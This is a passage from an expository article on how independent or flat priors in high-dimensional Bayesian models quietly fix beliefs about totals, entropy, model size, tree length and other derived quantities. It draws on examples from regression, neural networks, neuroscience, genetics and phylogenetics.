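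A joint prior can be the worse choice when one coefficient is special. Riha and colleagues simulated randomised trials with 150 people, a treatment and 100 background variables. They compared using an R2D2 prior for all the coefficients with using it only for the background variables and giving the treatment a separate normal prior. For trials where treatment accounted for 20% of the explained variance, the table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the true treatment effect, and the root mean squared error of the estimates.

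| Model | Coverage, true R² = 0.2 | Error, true R² = 0.2 | Coverage, true R² = 0.8 | Error, true R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 92% | 0.27 | 94% | 0.15 |
| Independent normals | 87% | 0.30 | 88% | 0.16 |
| R2D2 for everything | 12% | 0.61 | 39% | 0.34 |
| Separate prior for treatment | 90% | 0.27 | 90% | 0.14 |

When treatment is one of 101 coefficients that the prior does not distinguish, its expected share of the signal variance is 1/101, and that share falls with every background variable the analyst adds. The prior therefore shrinks the estimated treatment effect heavily towards zero. A prior that ties unknowns together is justified only to the extent that there are grounds for treating them alike, but a trial's designers usually have more reason to expect an effect from the treatment than from any one background variable.

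### Neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer resembles a regression on predictors that the network computes. Each of its N hidden units turns the input x into a number hⱼ(x), and the output is v₁h₁(x) + … + v_Nh_N(x). In a Bayesian neural network, the output weights vⱼ and the weights inside the hidden units all have priors. If the output weights are independent with a fixed variance, the prior variance of the output grows in proportion to N, just as it grows with the number of predictors d in a regression.

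Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, observed that a prior on a network's weights has no direct meaning and matters through the prior it implies for the functions the network computes. He showed how to choose weight priors so that the implied prior over functions has a sensible limit as the network gets wider. For normal priors on the output weights, the variance should be proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. Neal concluded that people using such priors don't need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. Three decades later, Riha and colleagues made a similar argument for regression.

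With normal output weights, the limit is a Gaussian process. For given hidden units, the prior covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′ is proportional to the average of hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) over the N units. This average settles on a fixed value as N grows, so the prior concentrates on one covariance for each pair of inputs, and an extremely wide network of this kind cannot learn from data how closely the outputs are related. Output weights with very heavy tails avoid this because a few hidden units then dominate the sum, much as a few draws dominate a Cauchy average.

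Networks of finite width are harder to analyse. *Exact marginal prior distributions* (2021) derives the exact output prior for some of them, but says that priors over functions are well understood only in the infinite-width limit. For large networks, the practical approach is to draw weights from the prior and look at the resulting functions.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) puts an independent standard normal prior on every weight of ResNet-20, a network that sorts images into ten classes. A typical draw from this prior produced a network that assigned high probability to the same few classes for almost every training image. These classes varied from draw to draw, so the average over 100 draws gave each class a probability of roughly 10%. The prior was thus suitably vague about any single image, but it put nearly all its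 probability on most images belonging to the same few classes. A common rule for scaling the weights led to similar results.

Wenzel and colleagues found that their networks predicted better after they sharpened the posterior, which amounts to counting each training example many times. They called the sharpened posterior a cold posterior and suspected that this prior helped explain the improvement. The effect was stronger in larger networks, and no choice of prior variance removed it, but they considered the evidence against the prior inconclusive.

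*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports that heavy-tailed priors removed the effect in fully connected networks, which is evidence that a badly chosen prior caused it there. In ResNets, however, correlated normal priors improved performance but made the effect slightly larger. The effect is therefore mixed evidence about the prior. Draws from the prior show directly what it implies, though not how much that harms a network trained on plenty of images.

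### The case for simple weight priors

Many researchers consider independent normal weight priors good enough. The review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes a common argument that modellers should express their assumptions through the network's architecture rather than through the prior on its weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* finds that the details of weight priors can have a fairly small effect on performance, and finds no strong evidence that standard normal priors are especially bad.

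*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) recommends normal priors with equal variances, partly because they respect many of a network's symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units changes neither the function the network computes nor the prior density.

They also explain why the posterior for each weight can look almost the same as its prior. Their simplest example has one input, M hidden units and no nonlinearity. The network computes a straight line whose slope is the sum of M products of two weights. Suppose the data determine the slope exactly, which is all that matters for prediction. When M is large, each weight still has mean 0 and nearly its prior variance, and the two weights in each product have a covariance of only the slope divided by M. In larger networks, Kobialka and colleagues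 drew up to 10 million posterior samples and found complex correlations between weights, with no sign that the networks were unaffected by the data.

These results show that a posterior resembling its prior can still be useful, but not that the prior over functions is reasonable. With standard normal weights and M = 10,000, the slope in the simple example has a prior standard deviation of 100. Such a vague prior on a single number is usually harmless because a few observations will overwhelm it. A prior that concentrates on a few image classes, or on R² near 1, is harder to correct with data. Whether simple weight priors are safe therefore depends on which derived quantities they tightly constrain.

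### Priors on functions

The alternative is to state beliefs about functions directly, such as that they are smooth or periodic, usually with a Gaussian process. The software package *laplax* (2025) lets users put a Gaussian process prior on the function instead of the weights. According to its documentation, it is virtually impossible to formulate a good prior on weights that nobody can interpret. Another approach is to adjust a network until its own prior behaves like the chosen process. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) does this by tuning both the weight priors and the activation functions, which determine how hidden units respond to their inputs, and finds that one wide hidden layer is enough. *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* (2026) uses a similar adjustment to decide which weights need to be uncertain.

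*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) cites several studies in which function priors made the search for good designs more robust, whereas networks with weight priors were sensitive to their settings.

*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) compares ways of using prior knowledge encoded in a network whose weights were written directly rather than trained. The methods were tested on six tasks with 10 or 20 labelled examples and scored on how well they ranked new cases, where 1 is perfect. Using the written network as a starting prediction and training a second network on the remaining error raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.65. Using the written weights as the mean of a normal prior with variance 1 lowered the score of a network fitted by a different method from 0.45 to 0.21. The written network used a few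 hidden units with large weights, so a prior centred on it held all the other units near zero. The two results come from different fitting methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the prior, but they show that sound knowledge about a function can harm predictions when it is expressed as a prior on weights.

Priors on functions can concentrate too. In a standard Gaussian process over ten inputs, with correlations that fade over about a tenth of each input's range, the analyst can make the function's value at any one point as uncertain as they like. But the function's average over all possible inputs has a standard deviation less than a thousandth of the one at a single point, because it combines a huge number of nearly independent regions. An analyst who is unsure of the function's overall level has to include that uncertainty separately, for instance by adding an unknown constant to the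 function.

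## What does a flat prior over tables, models or trees say about their overall shape?

In a regression, an analyst can at least see the prior she has given each coefficient. In other models the unknown is a single structured object, such as a table of probabilities, a list of the variables that matter or an evolutionary tree. A flat prior treats every possible object as equally likely. When the object has many parts, this is a very strong prior on its overall shape, even though it looks neutral, because almost all the possible objects have nearly the same shape.

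### Probability tables

A neuroscientist wants to know how varied a nerve cell's responses are. She sorts each response into one of K = 1,000 possible firing patterns, where pattern i has an unknown probability qᵢ. The usual measure of variety is the entropy,

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + … + q_K log₂ q_K),

in units called bits. The entropy is 0 if the cell always produces the same pattern, 3.32 if it uses ten patterns equally often, and 9.97 if it uses all 1,000 equally often.

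The standard prior for a table like this is the Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to q₁^(β−1) × … × q_K^(β−1). Setting β = 1 makes it flat, so that all tables whose entries add up to 1 have the same density. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2001), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, showed that when K is large, fixing β at any value almost fixes the entropy. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the prior mean and variance of the entropy are

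E(H) = ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1),

Var(H) = [(β + 1)/(Kβ + 1)] ψ′(β + 1) − ψ′(Kβ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function) and ψ′ is its derivative. For β = 1 and K = 1,000, the mean reduces to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, which is 6.49, and the standard deviation is 0.017. Dividing by ln 2 converts these to 9.36 bits and 0.025 bits. Before recording anything, the neuroscientist is 95% sure that the entropy lies between 9.31 and 9.40 bits.

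The entries of the table are nearly independent, except that they have to add up to 1. One way to draw a table from the flat prior is to draw 1,000 independent numbers from the same exponential distribution and divide each by their total. Nearly every table drawn this way has about the same mix of common and rare patterns, and the entropy depends only on this mix. About 14% of the patterns have more than twice the average probability, and about 10% have less than a tenth of it.

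Other values of β give a different mix but fix it just as firmly, except when β is very small.

| β | Mean entropy (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.91 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 9.36 | 0.025 |

Statisticians have recommended several of these values as defaults. The standard deviation peaks at about 0.61 bits, near β = 1/K, however many patterns there are.

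Suppose the cell really uses only ten of the patterns, all equally often. If nᵢ of the neuroscientist's N recordings show pattern i, her estimate of qᵢ is (nᵢ + β)/(N + Kβ), so the flat prior acts like 1,000 extra recordings, one of each pattern. If the ten patterns turn up equally often in her data, her posterior for the entropy is as follows.

| Recordings | Posterior mean (bits) | Posterior standard deviation (bits) | True value (bits) |
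|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.20 | 0.03 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 7.30 | 0.07 | 3.32 |
| 10,000 | 4.30 | 0.03 | 3.32 |

After 100 recordings she has seen the same ten patterns over and over, but her estimate has hardly moved and is about 170 standard deviations from the truth. After 10,000 recordings, ten for every possible pattern, it is still a full bit too high. The posterior is narrow because the 990 unseen patterns still share a good deal of probability, and the prior alone determines how they share it. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek saw the same thing when they drew a table with β = 0.02 and estimated its entropy using β = 0.001 and β = 1. They described the resulting estimates as "very certain but nonetheless incorrect".

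Using the observed frequencies as the probabilities works for this cell, which has no rare patterns, but it usually underestimates the entropy because it leaves out any patterns the sample missed.

### Spreading the prior over entropy

Nemenman and colleagues proposed a correction that makes use of the problem. Each β puts a narrow spike of prior probability at one value of the entropy, and raising β from zero to infinity moves the spike from 0 to log₂ K. They treated β as an unknown hyperparameter, so the prior on entropy became a mixture of these spikes. They gave β a prior density proportional to dE(H)/dβ, which makes the expected entropy uniform over its whole range. The data can then favour some values of β over others.

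With this prior, the same 100 recordings give the neuroscientist an estimate of about 3.4 bits. The estimate changes mainly because some patterns repeat. If the cell were using hundreds of patterns, she would rarely have recorded the same one ten times, so the repeats favour a small β. In simulations with 1,000 possible outcomes, Nemenman and colleagues got within about 10% of the true entropy from only 30 observations, for tables typical of the Dirichlet family. That is too few observations to determine all the probabilities, but it can be enough to estimate their entropy.

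The mixture still assumes something about what the sample has missed. A single β governs both the common outcomes and the rare ones, so fitting it to the common outcomes also determines the estimate of how many rare ones there are. This fails in an example from Nemenman (2002), *Inference of Entropies of Discrete Random Variables with Unknown Cardinalities*, where one outcome has probability 1/2 and a vast number of others share the rest equally. The true entropy grows without limit as the number of outcomes grows, but the repeats in a sample come almost entirely from the one common outcome and make the table look simple.

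The estimates failed less badly for Zipf's distribution, in which an outcome's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language. They were off by about two posterior standard deviations between 100 and 1,000 observations. The best-fitting β rose from 0.09 at 100 observations to 0.49 at 10,000, which was a warning sign. For a table that the Dirichlet family could describe, β stayed near 0.02 throughout.

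Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, use a more flexible family with two hyperparameters, which allows long tails with an unlimited number of rare outcomes. Its typical tables match the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* and the firing patterns of 27 retinal cells better than those of a simpler family do. But fixing both hyperparameters again makes the prior on entropy narrow, so they had to mix over both. No such refinement can work for every table. Hernández, Roman and Nemenman (2022), in *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation*, point out that no estimator is unbiased for all distributions when data are this scarce, and that entropy can't be estimated from a sample with no repeats.

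A prior that is suitably vague about entropy may be unsuitable for other questions. Suppose the neuroscientist records the cell under two conditions and asks how much its responses differ. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q₁ ln(q₁/t₁) + … + q_K ln(q_K/t_K), where q and t are the two tables. It is zero when the tables are identical. If each table has an independent flat prior, the prior mean of the divergence is 1 − 1/K. For 1,000 patterns the standard deviation is about 0.05, so she is 95% sure before seeing any data that the divergence lies between 0.9 and 1.1. She has practically ruled out that the change of conditions makes no difference, which may be what she wants to test.

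Camaglia, Nemenman and colleagues deal with this in *Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical systems* (2023) by mixing over a separate β for each table. They choose weights that spread the prior on the divergence evenly across orders of magnitude. In their tests, the estimator generally beat the alternatives, especially for tables with many categories. These weights differ from those that flatten the prior on entropy, so an analyst has to know which quantity she wants to estimate before choosing them.

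### Lists of variables

A medical researcher wants to know which of 100 variables affect a disease. Each variable is either in the model or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible models. If she gives every model the same prior probability, each variable is in the model with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. This is the prior over histories that Carnap rejected, with variables in place of events.

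With 100 candidate variables, a flat prior over models includes each variable with probability 1/2, so the number included has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The probability that 20 or fewer matter is about 6 in 10 billion, even though researchers usually screen a long list of candidates because they expect most of them to be irrelevant.

The data don't automatically correct for this. Bayesian model comparison penalises models with more coefficients because they spread their predictions over more possible data sets. But that penalty depends only on the two models being compared, as Scott and Berger (2010) explain in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*. It stays the same whether the researcher picked a variable from a list of ten or 10,000, although the longer list offers many more chances for an irrelevant variable to look useful.

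Their correction, like Carnap's, makes every count equally likely by giving the inclusion rate p a uniform prior instead of fixing it at 1/2. For m candidate variables, a particular model that includes k of them then has prior probability

1/(m + 1) × 1/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of models of that size. With 100 candidates, the probability that 20 or fewer matter rises from 6 in 10 billion to 21/101, or 21%. Each variable taken alone still has a 50% chance of being in the model, so the two priors agree completely about every single variable.

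The new prior also adjusts for the number of candidate variables. It makes the model with no variables 30 times as probable as any particular one-variable model when there are 30 candidates, and 60 times as probable when there are 60. When most candidates turn out to be useless, the posterior for p moves towards zero, so each remaining variable needs stronger evidence to be included.

Scott and Berger showed the difference on simulated data with ten real predictors and a growing number of noise variables. In the table, a variable counts as found if its posterior probability of being in the model was above one half.

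| Noise variables | Even odds: real found | Even odds: noise found | Unknown rate: real found | Unknown rate: noise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 90 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

With 90 noise variables, even odds led to more false discoveries than true ones. Treating the rate as unknown eliminated the false discoveries but also missed three real predictors that even odds had found. These had smaller coefficients, and among 100 candidates they were hard to distinguish from noise variables that fit well by chance. This is one simulated data set, and whether avoiding false discoveries is worth missing real predictors depends on how harmful a false discovery is. When nearly every candidate was a real predictor, treating the rate as unknown found more of them than even odds did, because the posterior for p moved up instead of down.

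The choice also affects results on real data. In a model of ozone levels near Los Angeles with 65 candidate terms, switching to an unknown rate lowered the posterior probability of most terms. The probability for one of the ten atmospheric variables fell from 83% to 42%, though the probability for an interaction between two others rose from 71% to 86%.

Some analysts save computation by plugging in the single value of p that best fits the data. Scott and Berger prove that this can recreate an extreme form of the original problem. If the model with no variables fits even slightly better than every other model, the best-fitting p is exactly zero, and the procedure assigns that model a probability of 1. The model with every variable also gets a probability of 1 if it fits best. Keeping a whole distribution over p avoids this.

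### Networks

The same arithmetic applies to networks, where the effect is stronger because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 50 genes are directly linked. There are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 possible links. If she treats every network as equally likely, the number of links has mean 612.5 and standard deviation 17.5. She is therefore 95% sure that between 47% and 53% of pairs are linked, and she assigns a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴ to a network in which at most a fifth are linked.

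A uniform prior on a link rate shared by all genes leaves the density of the network open, but it still favors networks whose links are spread fairly evenly across genes. If the rate is 10%, a gene has about five links on average, and the chance that a given gene has 25 or more is below one in a trillion. Yet many biological networks have a few hubs that link to a large share of the other nodes. A biologist who expects hubs needs to let the rate vary from gene to gene.

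### Evolutionary trees

An evolutionary tree shows how a group of species descended from common ancestors. Biologists estimate the tree from DNA and measure each branch's length as the expected number of substitutions (changes from one DNA letter to another) per site in the sequence. An unrooted tree of n species in which every split is two-way has 2n − 3 branches, so a tree of 100 species has 197.

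A common prior gives each branch an independent exponential distribution with mean 0.1. This is vague for a single branch, since the standard deviation is as large as the mean. But the total length of all 197 branches has mean 19.7 and standard deviation 1.4, and lies between 17.0 and 22.5 with 95% probability. The probability of a total below 5 is about 10⁻⁵⁵. Lewis (2026) warns students about this in a phylogenetics course, using a tree of 100 branches whose total length has a prior mean of 10.

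The joint density is highest for a tree of zero length, but most of the prior probability lies well away from zero length because the volume of possible branch lengths that add up to a total T, across 197 branches, grows in proportion to T¹⁹⁶. A normal prior in many dimensions likewise has most of its probability far from its peak.

An idealised calculation shows how this distorts the estimates. Suppose a biologist could count the substitutions on each branch directly. The DNA sequence has 1,000 sites, and the species are closely related, so each of the tree's 197 branches has a true length of only 0.001, for a total of 0.197. He counts 197 substitutions over the whole tree, the expected number. For Poisson counts, an exponential prior has nearly the same effect as adding one substitution to every branch. His posterior for the total length is therefore centred on (197 + 197)/1,010, or 0.39,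 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so he is confident that the tree is about twice its true length. If the species were so similar that he counted only 20 substitutions, his estimate would be nearly eleven times too long. Real analyses are harder because biologists have to infer the substitutions from species alive today.

Exaggerated trees turned up in published work. In 2010 Brown, Hedtke and colleagues examined six data sets for which Bayesian analyses had returned extremely long trees, far from the maximum likelihood estimates (the trees under which the data are most probable). In 2012 Rannala, Zhu and Yang proposed a replacement called the compound Dirichlet prior. It has two steps:

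1. Draw the total length T from a diffuse distribution.
2. Divide T among the branches using a Dirichlet distribution.

The old prior also has this form, because independent exponential branch lengths are equivalent to drawing T from a narrow gamma distribution and dividing it among the branches with a flat Dirichlet. The replacement can therefore keep the flat Dirichlet and change only the prior on T.

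In the idealised example, an exponential prior on T with mean 10 acts like one extra substitution on the whole tree, rather than one on each branch. The posterior estimate of T becomes 0.198, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Raising the prior mean from 10 to 1,000 changes this estimate by about 0.01%.

*Robustness of compound Dirichlet priors for Bayesian inference of branch lengths* (2012) reports similar behaviour in real data. It adds the new compound prior to MrBayes, a widely used program for estimating trees, and reanalyses the six problem data sets. The default exponential priors again produced extremely long trees, while the compound prior gave lengths much closer to the maximum likelihood estimates. Those lengths hardly changed when the prior mean of T was varied over several orders of magnitude.

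Brown, Rannala and their colleagues had suspected both a prior that favours long branches and sampling algorithms that get stuck among long trees. Changing the prior in the reanalysis largely removed the problem, so the prior is probably the main cause, though a better prior may also make the sampling easier. But the compound prior's default settings still did not recover the maximum likelihood length for every data set, according to *EmpPrior*, a paper on setting branch-length priors using data on the same genes from other groups of species.

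Recent versions of MrBayes use a compound prior by default, with an exponential distribution of mean 10 on the tree's total length. This gives a 95% range of about 0.25 to 37, whatever the number of species. *Stepwise Bayesian inference of phylogeny*, a tutorial for the program RevBayes, still gives the branches independent exponential priors with mean 0.1. Reusing that code for a large tree builds in a strong prior belief about its total length.

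Even the compound prior considerably constrains a tree's shape. The branches' shares of the total length add up to 1, so they form a probability table, and a flat Dirichlet nearly fixes how uneven they are. In a tree with 197 branches, the longest typically accounts for about 3% of the total length. The chance that any branch accounts for more than 20% is around 2 in 10¹⁷, although a single fast-evolving or distantly related species could easily produce such a branch. A biologist who wants to allow for such a branch also has to put a prior on the unevenness, as the neuroscientist did by treating β as unknown.

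## When do the data fail to correct a hidden belief?

A pharmacologist measures the effect of one compound 1,000 times. Each measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and her prior on the effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior has the same influence as one extra measurement of zero. If the true effect is 1, her posterior has a mean of about 0.999 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the prior hardly matters.

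Her colleague measures 1,000 compounds once each and gives every effect the same independent prior. Suppose that all 1,000 true effects are 1. The prior again counts as one extra measurement per compound, but he has only one real measurement of each, so his estimate for each compound is half of what he measured. His posterior for the average effect has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so the true value is 22 standard deviations from the mean. The plain average of his measurements would have been about 1, with a standard error of 0.03.

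Yet the colleague's estimates of individual compounds are better than the raw measurements. Halving a measurement cuts its random error from 1 to 0.5 and introduces a bias of −0.5, so the root mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.71. When the estimates are summed over all compounds, the random errors partly cancel, leaving an error of about 16, but the biases add up to 500. If each of d estimates has bias b and an independent random error with standard deviation s, their total has bias db and random error s√d, so the bias is larger once d exceeds (s/b)². Measuring more compounds once each would only make him more confident in the wrong average.

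Surveys are a more extreme case, because most of the unknowns have no data. Suppose each of a million people has their own chance of answering yes to a question, with independent flat priors, and a pollster asks 1,000 of them. If 900 say yes, the posterior mean of the average chance is only 0.5001, for the same reason that Carnap's observer learned nothing from 100 individuals. Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, says priors like this "deny learning".

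### Stein's example

In 1959 the statistician Charles Stein showed that flat priors can fail as badly for the sum of squares as the colleague's prior did for the average. The colleague's trouble seems to come from a prior that was too narrow, and flat priors on the 1,000 effects would have given him the right average.

Let Yᵢ be the measurement of compound i and μᵢ its true effect, and suppose the colleague wants the total μ₁² + … + μ₁₀₀₀² to gauge the compounds' overall activity. With a flat prior, his posterior for μᵢ is normal with mean Yᵢ and variance 1. The calculation needs only the fact that the square of a normal variable with mean m and variance 1 has mean m² + 1.

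- Over repeated experiments, Yᵢ² averages μᵢ² + 1. If every true effect is 1, the true total is 1,000 and the sum of the squared measurements is about 2,000.
- Given the measurements, μᵢ² has a posterior mean of Yᵢ² + 1. The posterior mean of the total is therefore about 2,000 + 1,000, or 3,000.

The posterior variance of the total is 2 × 1,000 + 4 × (Y₁² + … + Y₁₀₀₀²), or about 10,000. The posterior standard deviation is therefore about 100, and the true total lies 20 standard deviations below the posterior mean. Subtracting 1,000 from the sum of the squared measurements gives a simple unbiased estimate, which is close to 1,000 with a standard error of 77.

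Dawid (2020) explains in *Fiducial inference then and now* that the sum of the squared measurements exceeds the true total by the number of means on average. Under the posterior, however, the sum falls short of the total by that same amount on average, so the posterior corrects the total in the wrong direction. In his example with 50 means, the 95% posterior interval runs from 109 to 196. It doesn't overlap the interval based on how the sum varies between experiments, which runs from 21 to 89.

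High-dimensional geometry also shows the error. The list of true effects has squared length 1,000. The measurement errors also have squared length of about 1,000 and are nearly at right angles to the true effects, so by Pythagoras's theorem the measurements have squared length of about 2,000. Gelman and colleagues note that a posterior of this kind lies almost entirely in a thin shell around the estimate. A draw from it therefore adds another step of squared length 1,000, again nearly at right angles, which brings the total to about 3,000.

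The flat prior also gives much more weight to larger totals. Volume grows so fast with distance from the centre that a flat density on 1,000 means gives the total t a density proportional to t⁴⁹⁹. Doubling the total multiplies its prior density by 2⁴⁹⁹, so the prior pulls the estimate upwards even though it is flat for each individual mean.

Stein was criticizing fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's attempt to derive probabilities for unknowns without a prior. According to *A geometric formulation of fiducial probability* (2012), Stein compared how often fiducial and ordinary confidence intervals would contain the true value, and found a large difference. Flat priors give the same answer as fiducial inference in this problem, so his example is an equally strong objection to using them.

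### Efron's warning

In 1973, commenting on a paper about paradoxes of improper priors, Bradley Efron argued that very wide but proper normal priors have the same defect as the improper flat prior. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2015) recounts his example. There are 100 means, and the squared measurements add up to 200. The best unbiased estimate of the sum of the squared means is 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Independent normal priors with a large variance give an estimate of 300.

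If the colleague gives each of his 1,000 effects an independent normal prior with variance 300, he starts out nearly certain that the squared effects add up to about 300,000. If that were true, the squared measurements would add up to about 301,000. The prior's slight pull towards zero would subtract about 2,000 and the posterior would add back about 1,000, giving the correct total of 300,000. But his squared measurements add up to only 2,000, so the same pull subtracts only about 13, and nearly all of the added 1,000 remains.

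A hyperparameter can correct this. If the colleague treats the prior variance of the means as unknown, his measurements show that it is near 1, because their squares average 2 and noise accounts for 1 of that. His posterior for the total then centres near 1,000. But that variance gives him the same normal prior he started with, with mean 0 and variance 1, which still puts the average effect at 0.5. To get both the total and the average right, he needs a second hyperparameter, for the common mean.

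Efron gave another example to show how fixing the estimate of one quantity can spoil the estimate of another. Suppose 99 of 100 measurements look like pure noise, the last is 10, and the analyst wants the largest mean. The sensible estimate is about 10. If the prior gives all the means one shared, unknown variance, the estimate is about 5, because that variance is again near 1, which halves every measurement. Bhadra and colleagues tested several priors, including the horseshoe, on simulated data. The horseshoe gives each mean its own scale and multiplies all of these by a shared one. The table shows the posterior means from these tests.

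| Prior on the 100 means | Sum of squares, one mean of 10 and the rest 0 | Sum of squares, every mean 1 | Largest mean, one measurement of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normals, variance 300 | 278 | 309 | 9.9 |
| One shared scale | 80 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Horseshoe | 97 | 92 | 9.9 |
| True or sensible value | 100 | 100 | about 10 |

The posterior standard deviations for the sums were between 19 and 33, so both repairs were acceptable for the sum of squares, but only the horseshoe also worked for the largest mean.

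### When the data reveal only the total

Ritov and colleagues describe a range in which an analyst can estimate the sum of many squared means accurately but learn almost nothing about any single mean. Suppose each of k means is measured once with noise variance σ², and the typical squared mean is τ². If τ² is far below σ², no estimate of a single mean is much better than guessing zero. But the unbiased estimate of the sum of squared means has a relative error of roughly σ²/(√k τ²), which is small when τ² is well above σ²/√k.

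For example, suppose a million genetic variants each have a true effect of 0.2 or −0.2, and each effect is measured once with noise variance 1. One measurement gives very little information about one variant, but all of them together give a good estimate of the sum of squared effects. The true sum is 40,000, and the unbiased estimate is typically off by about 1,500. A geneticist uses independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. For any one variant, this prior is hardly different from the truth. Together, though, the priors imply that the sum of squares is 10,000, give or take 14, and her posterior mean for it is 10,003.

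The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the unbiased estimate. The weight on the unbiased estimate is (τ²/(σ² + τ²))², where τ² is now the prior variance. In this example, the weight is about 1 in 10,000. Ritov and colleagues point out that this weight is correct for someone who believes the prior, because the prior is far more precise about the total than the data are, so such a person loses little by ignoring the data.

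The geneticist's data contradict her prior. Under it, the squared measurements should add up to 1,010,000, give or take 1,400, but they add up to about 1,040,000. She would notice this if she compared the two figures, but applying Bayes' rule doesn't involve that comparison. If she made the prior variance a hyperparameter, the data would move it to about 0.04 and her estimate of the total would be right. Ritov and colleagues show that this repair fails in general for a weighted sum of squares, because the data then provide information about the average variance rather than the variance of the most heavily weighted terms.

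### The plug-in property

The posterior mean of a sum is the sum of the posterior means, and for any weights g₁, …, g_k,

E(g₁μ₁ + … + g_kμ_k | data) = g₁E(μ₁ | data) + … + g_kE(μ_k | data).

The posterior mean of a sum is the sum of the posterior means of its parts, which Ritov and colleagues call the plug-in property. It follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every prior. A Bayesian who reports posterior means must therefore use the same estimates of the parts in every sum. Other statisticians can pull noisy measurements towards a common value to estimate the individual means, then use the raw measurements to estimate a total.

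Bias in the individual estimates is often unavoidable. Suppose a mean is certain to lie within half a noise standard deviation of zero, and its prior is symmetric around zero. Ritov and colleagues prove that the posterior mean then falls short of the true value by more than three quarters of its size, on average. Similarly, the unbiased estimate of a squared mean, Yᵢ² − σ², can't be a posterior mean, because it is often negative and a squared mean never is.

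They demonstrated the consequences with two pictures supplied with Matlab, each 367 × 300 pixels. One shows a simulated jet of gas in space and the other a human spine. They added noise with a standard deviation of 13 to the jet picture and estimated its pixels using independent normal priors, with a mean close to the picture's true mean and a variance equal to its true variance of 316. The resulting picture looked much cleaner. They report that its mean squared error was about 65% smaller than that of the noisy picture, but their stated variances imply that it was about 65% as large, a reduction of about 35%.

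Then they estimated the sum of the jet's pixels, weighted by the spine picture. Over 1,000 simulations, the root mean squared error was 1.04 with the noisy pixels and 19.01 with the cleaner Bayesian pixels. Nearly all of the larger error came from a bias of 19.00.

The Bayesian estimate moves every pixel about 35% of the way towards the mean, so it darkens bright pixels and brightens dark ones. In a weighted sum, these biases cancel if the weights are unrelated to the brightness. Here the weights came from a picture that had nothing to do with the jet, but both pictures consist of large light and dark regions, which happened to overlap. The reported errors imply that the cosine of the angle between the weights and the jet's deviations from its mean was only about 0.12. With 110,100 independent pixels, that cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.003, so even this slight resemblance was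 nearly 40 standard deviations from what the prior implied.

A further experiment with the same pictures shows that the accuracy of the Bayesian estimate depends on whether the biases cancel. Ritov and colleagues estimated the sum of the jet's pixels, for which the biases should cancel because the prior had the right mean. When every pixel had the same number of observations, the Bayesian and raw estimates had nearly equal errors, 0.0071 and 0.0072. When the number of observations followed the brightness of the spine picture, the Bayesian estimate moved some regions towards the mean more than others, and its error was 0.05, compared with 0.009 for the raw estimate. James Robins and Ritov devised a sampling problem that relies on a similar link between the unknowns and how they are observed.

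### Whether anyone believed the prior

A Bayesian can reply that each of these estimators works well when the truth is drawn from its prior. If the jet's pixels were independent draws from the prior, the weighted sum of the cleaned pixels would have a root mean squared error of 0.84, compared with 1.04 for the noisy ones. Likewise, if the effects of the compounds studied by the pharmacologist's colleague had come from his prior, his posterior for the average would have been more accurate than the plain average. For any proper prior, 95% posterior intervals contain the truth 95% of the time when the truth is drawn from that prior. The estimators fail when the truth lies where the prior puts almost no probability.

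Ritov and colleagues accept this and prove a version of it. If some estimator converges to a quantity at a given rate whatever the truth is, then the posterior does too, except on a set of truths with prior probability zero. Ritov later argued that this guarantee is strong when there are few unknowns but very weak when there are thousands, because a set with probability near one under one prior can have probability near zero under a slightly different prior.

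The disagreement is therefore about whether the analyst believed the joint prior. Ritov and colleagues say that a prior describing a real physical process may justify the assumption that the biases cancel. If the prior expresses ignorance, or was chosen for mathematical convenience, they think the analyst should worry. Their own image prior is a case of convenience, because it treats pixels as independent even though neighbouring pixels in photographs are known to be alike as a rule. A prior that used this knowledge would have relied less on pulling each pixel towards the overall mean, and probably would have estimated this weighted sum better. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independent pixels, but weaker evidence against Bayesian estimates of pictures in general. Ritov and colleagues also prove that each prior in a broad class fails for some quantity, but the theorem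 doesn't establish how often an analyst will want that quantity.

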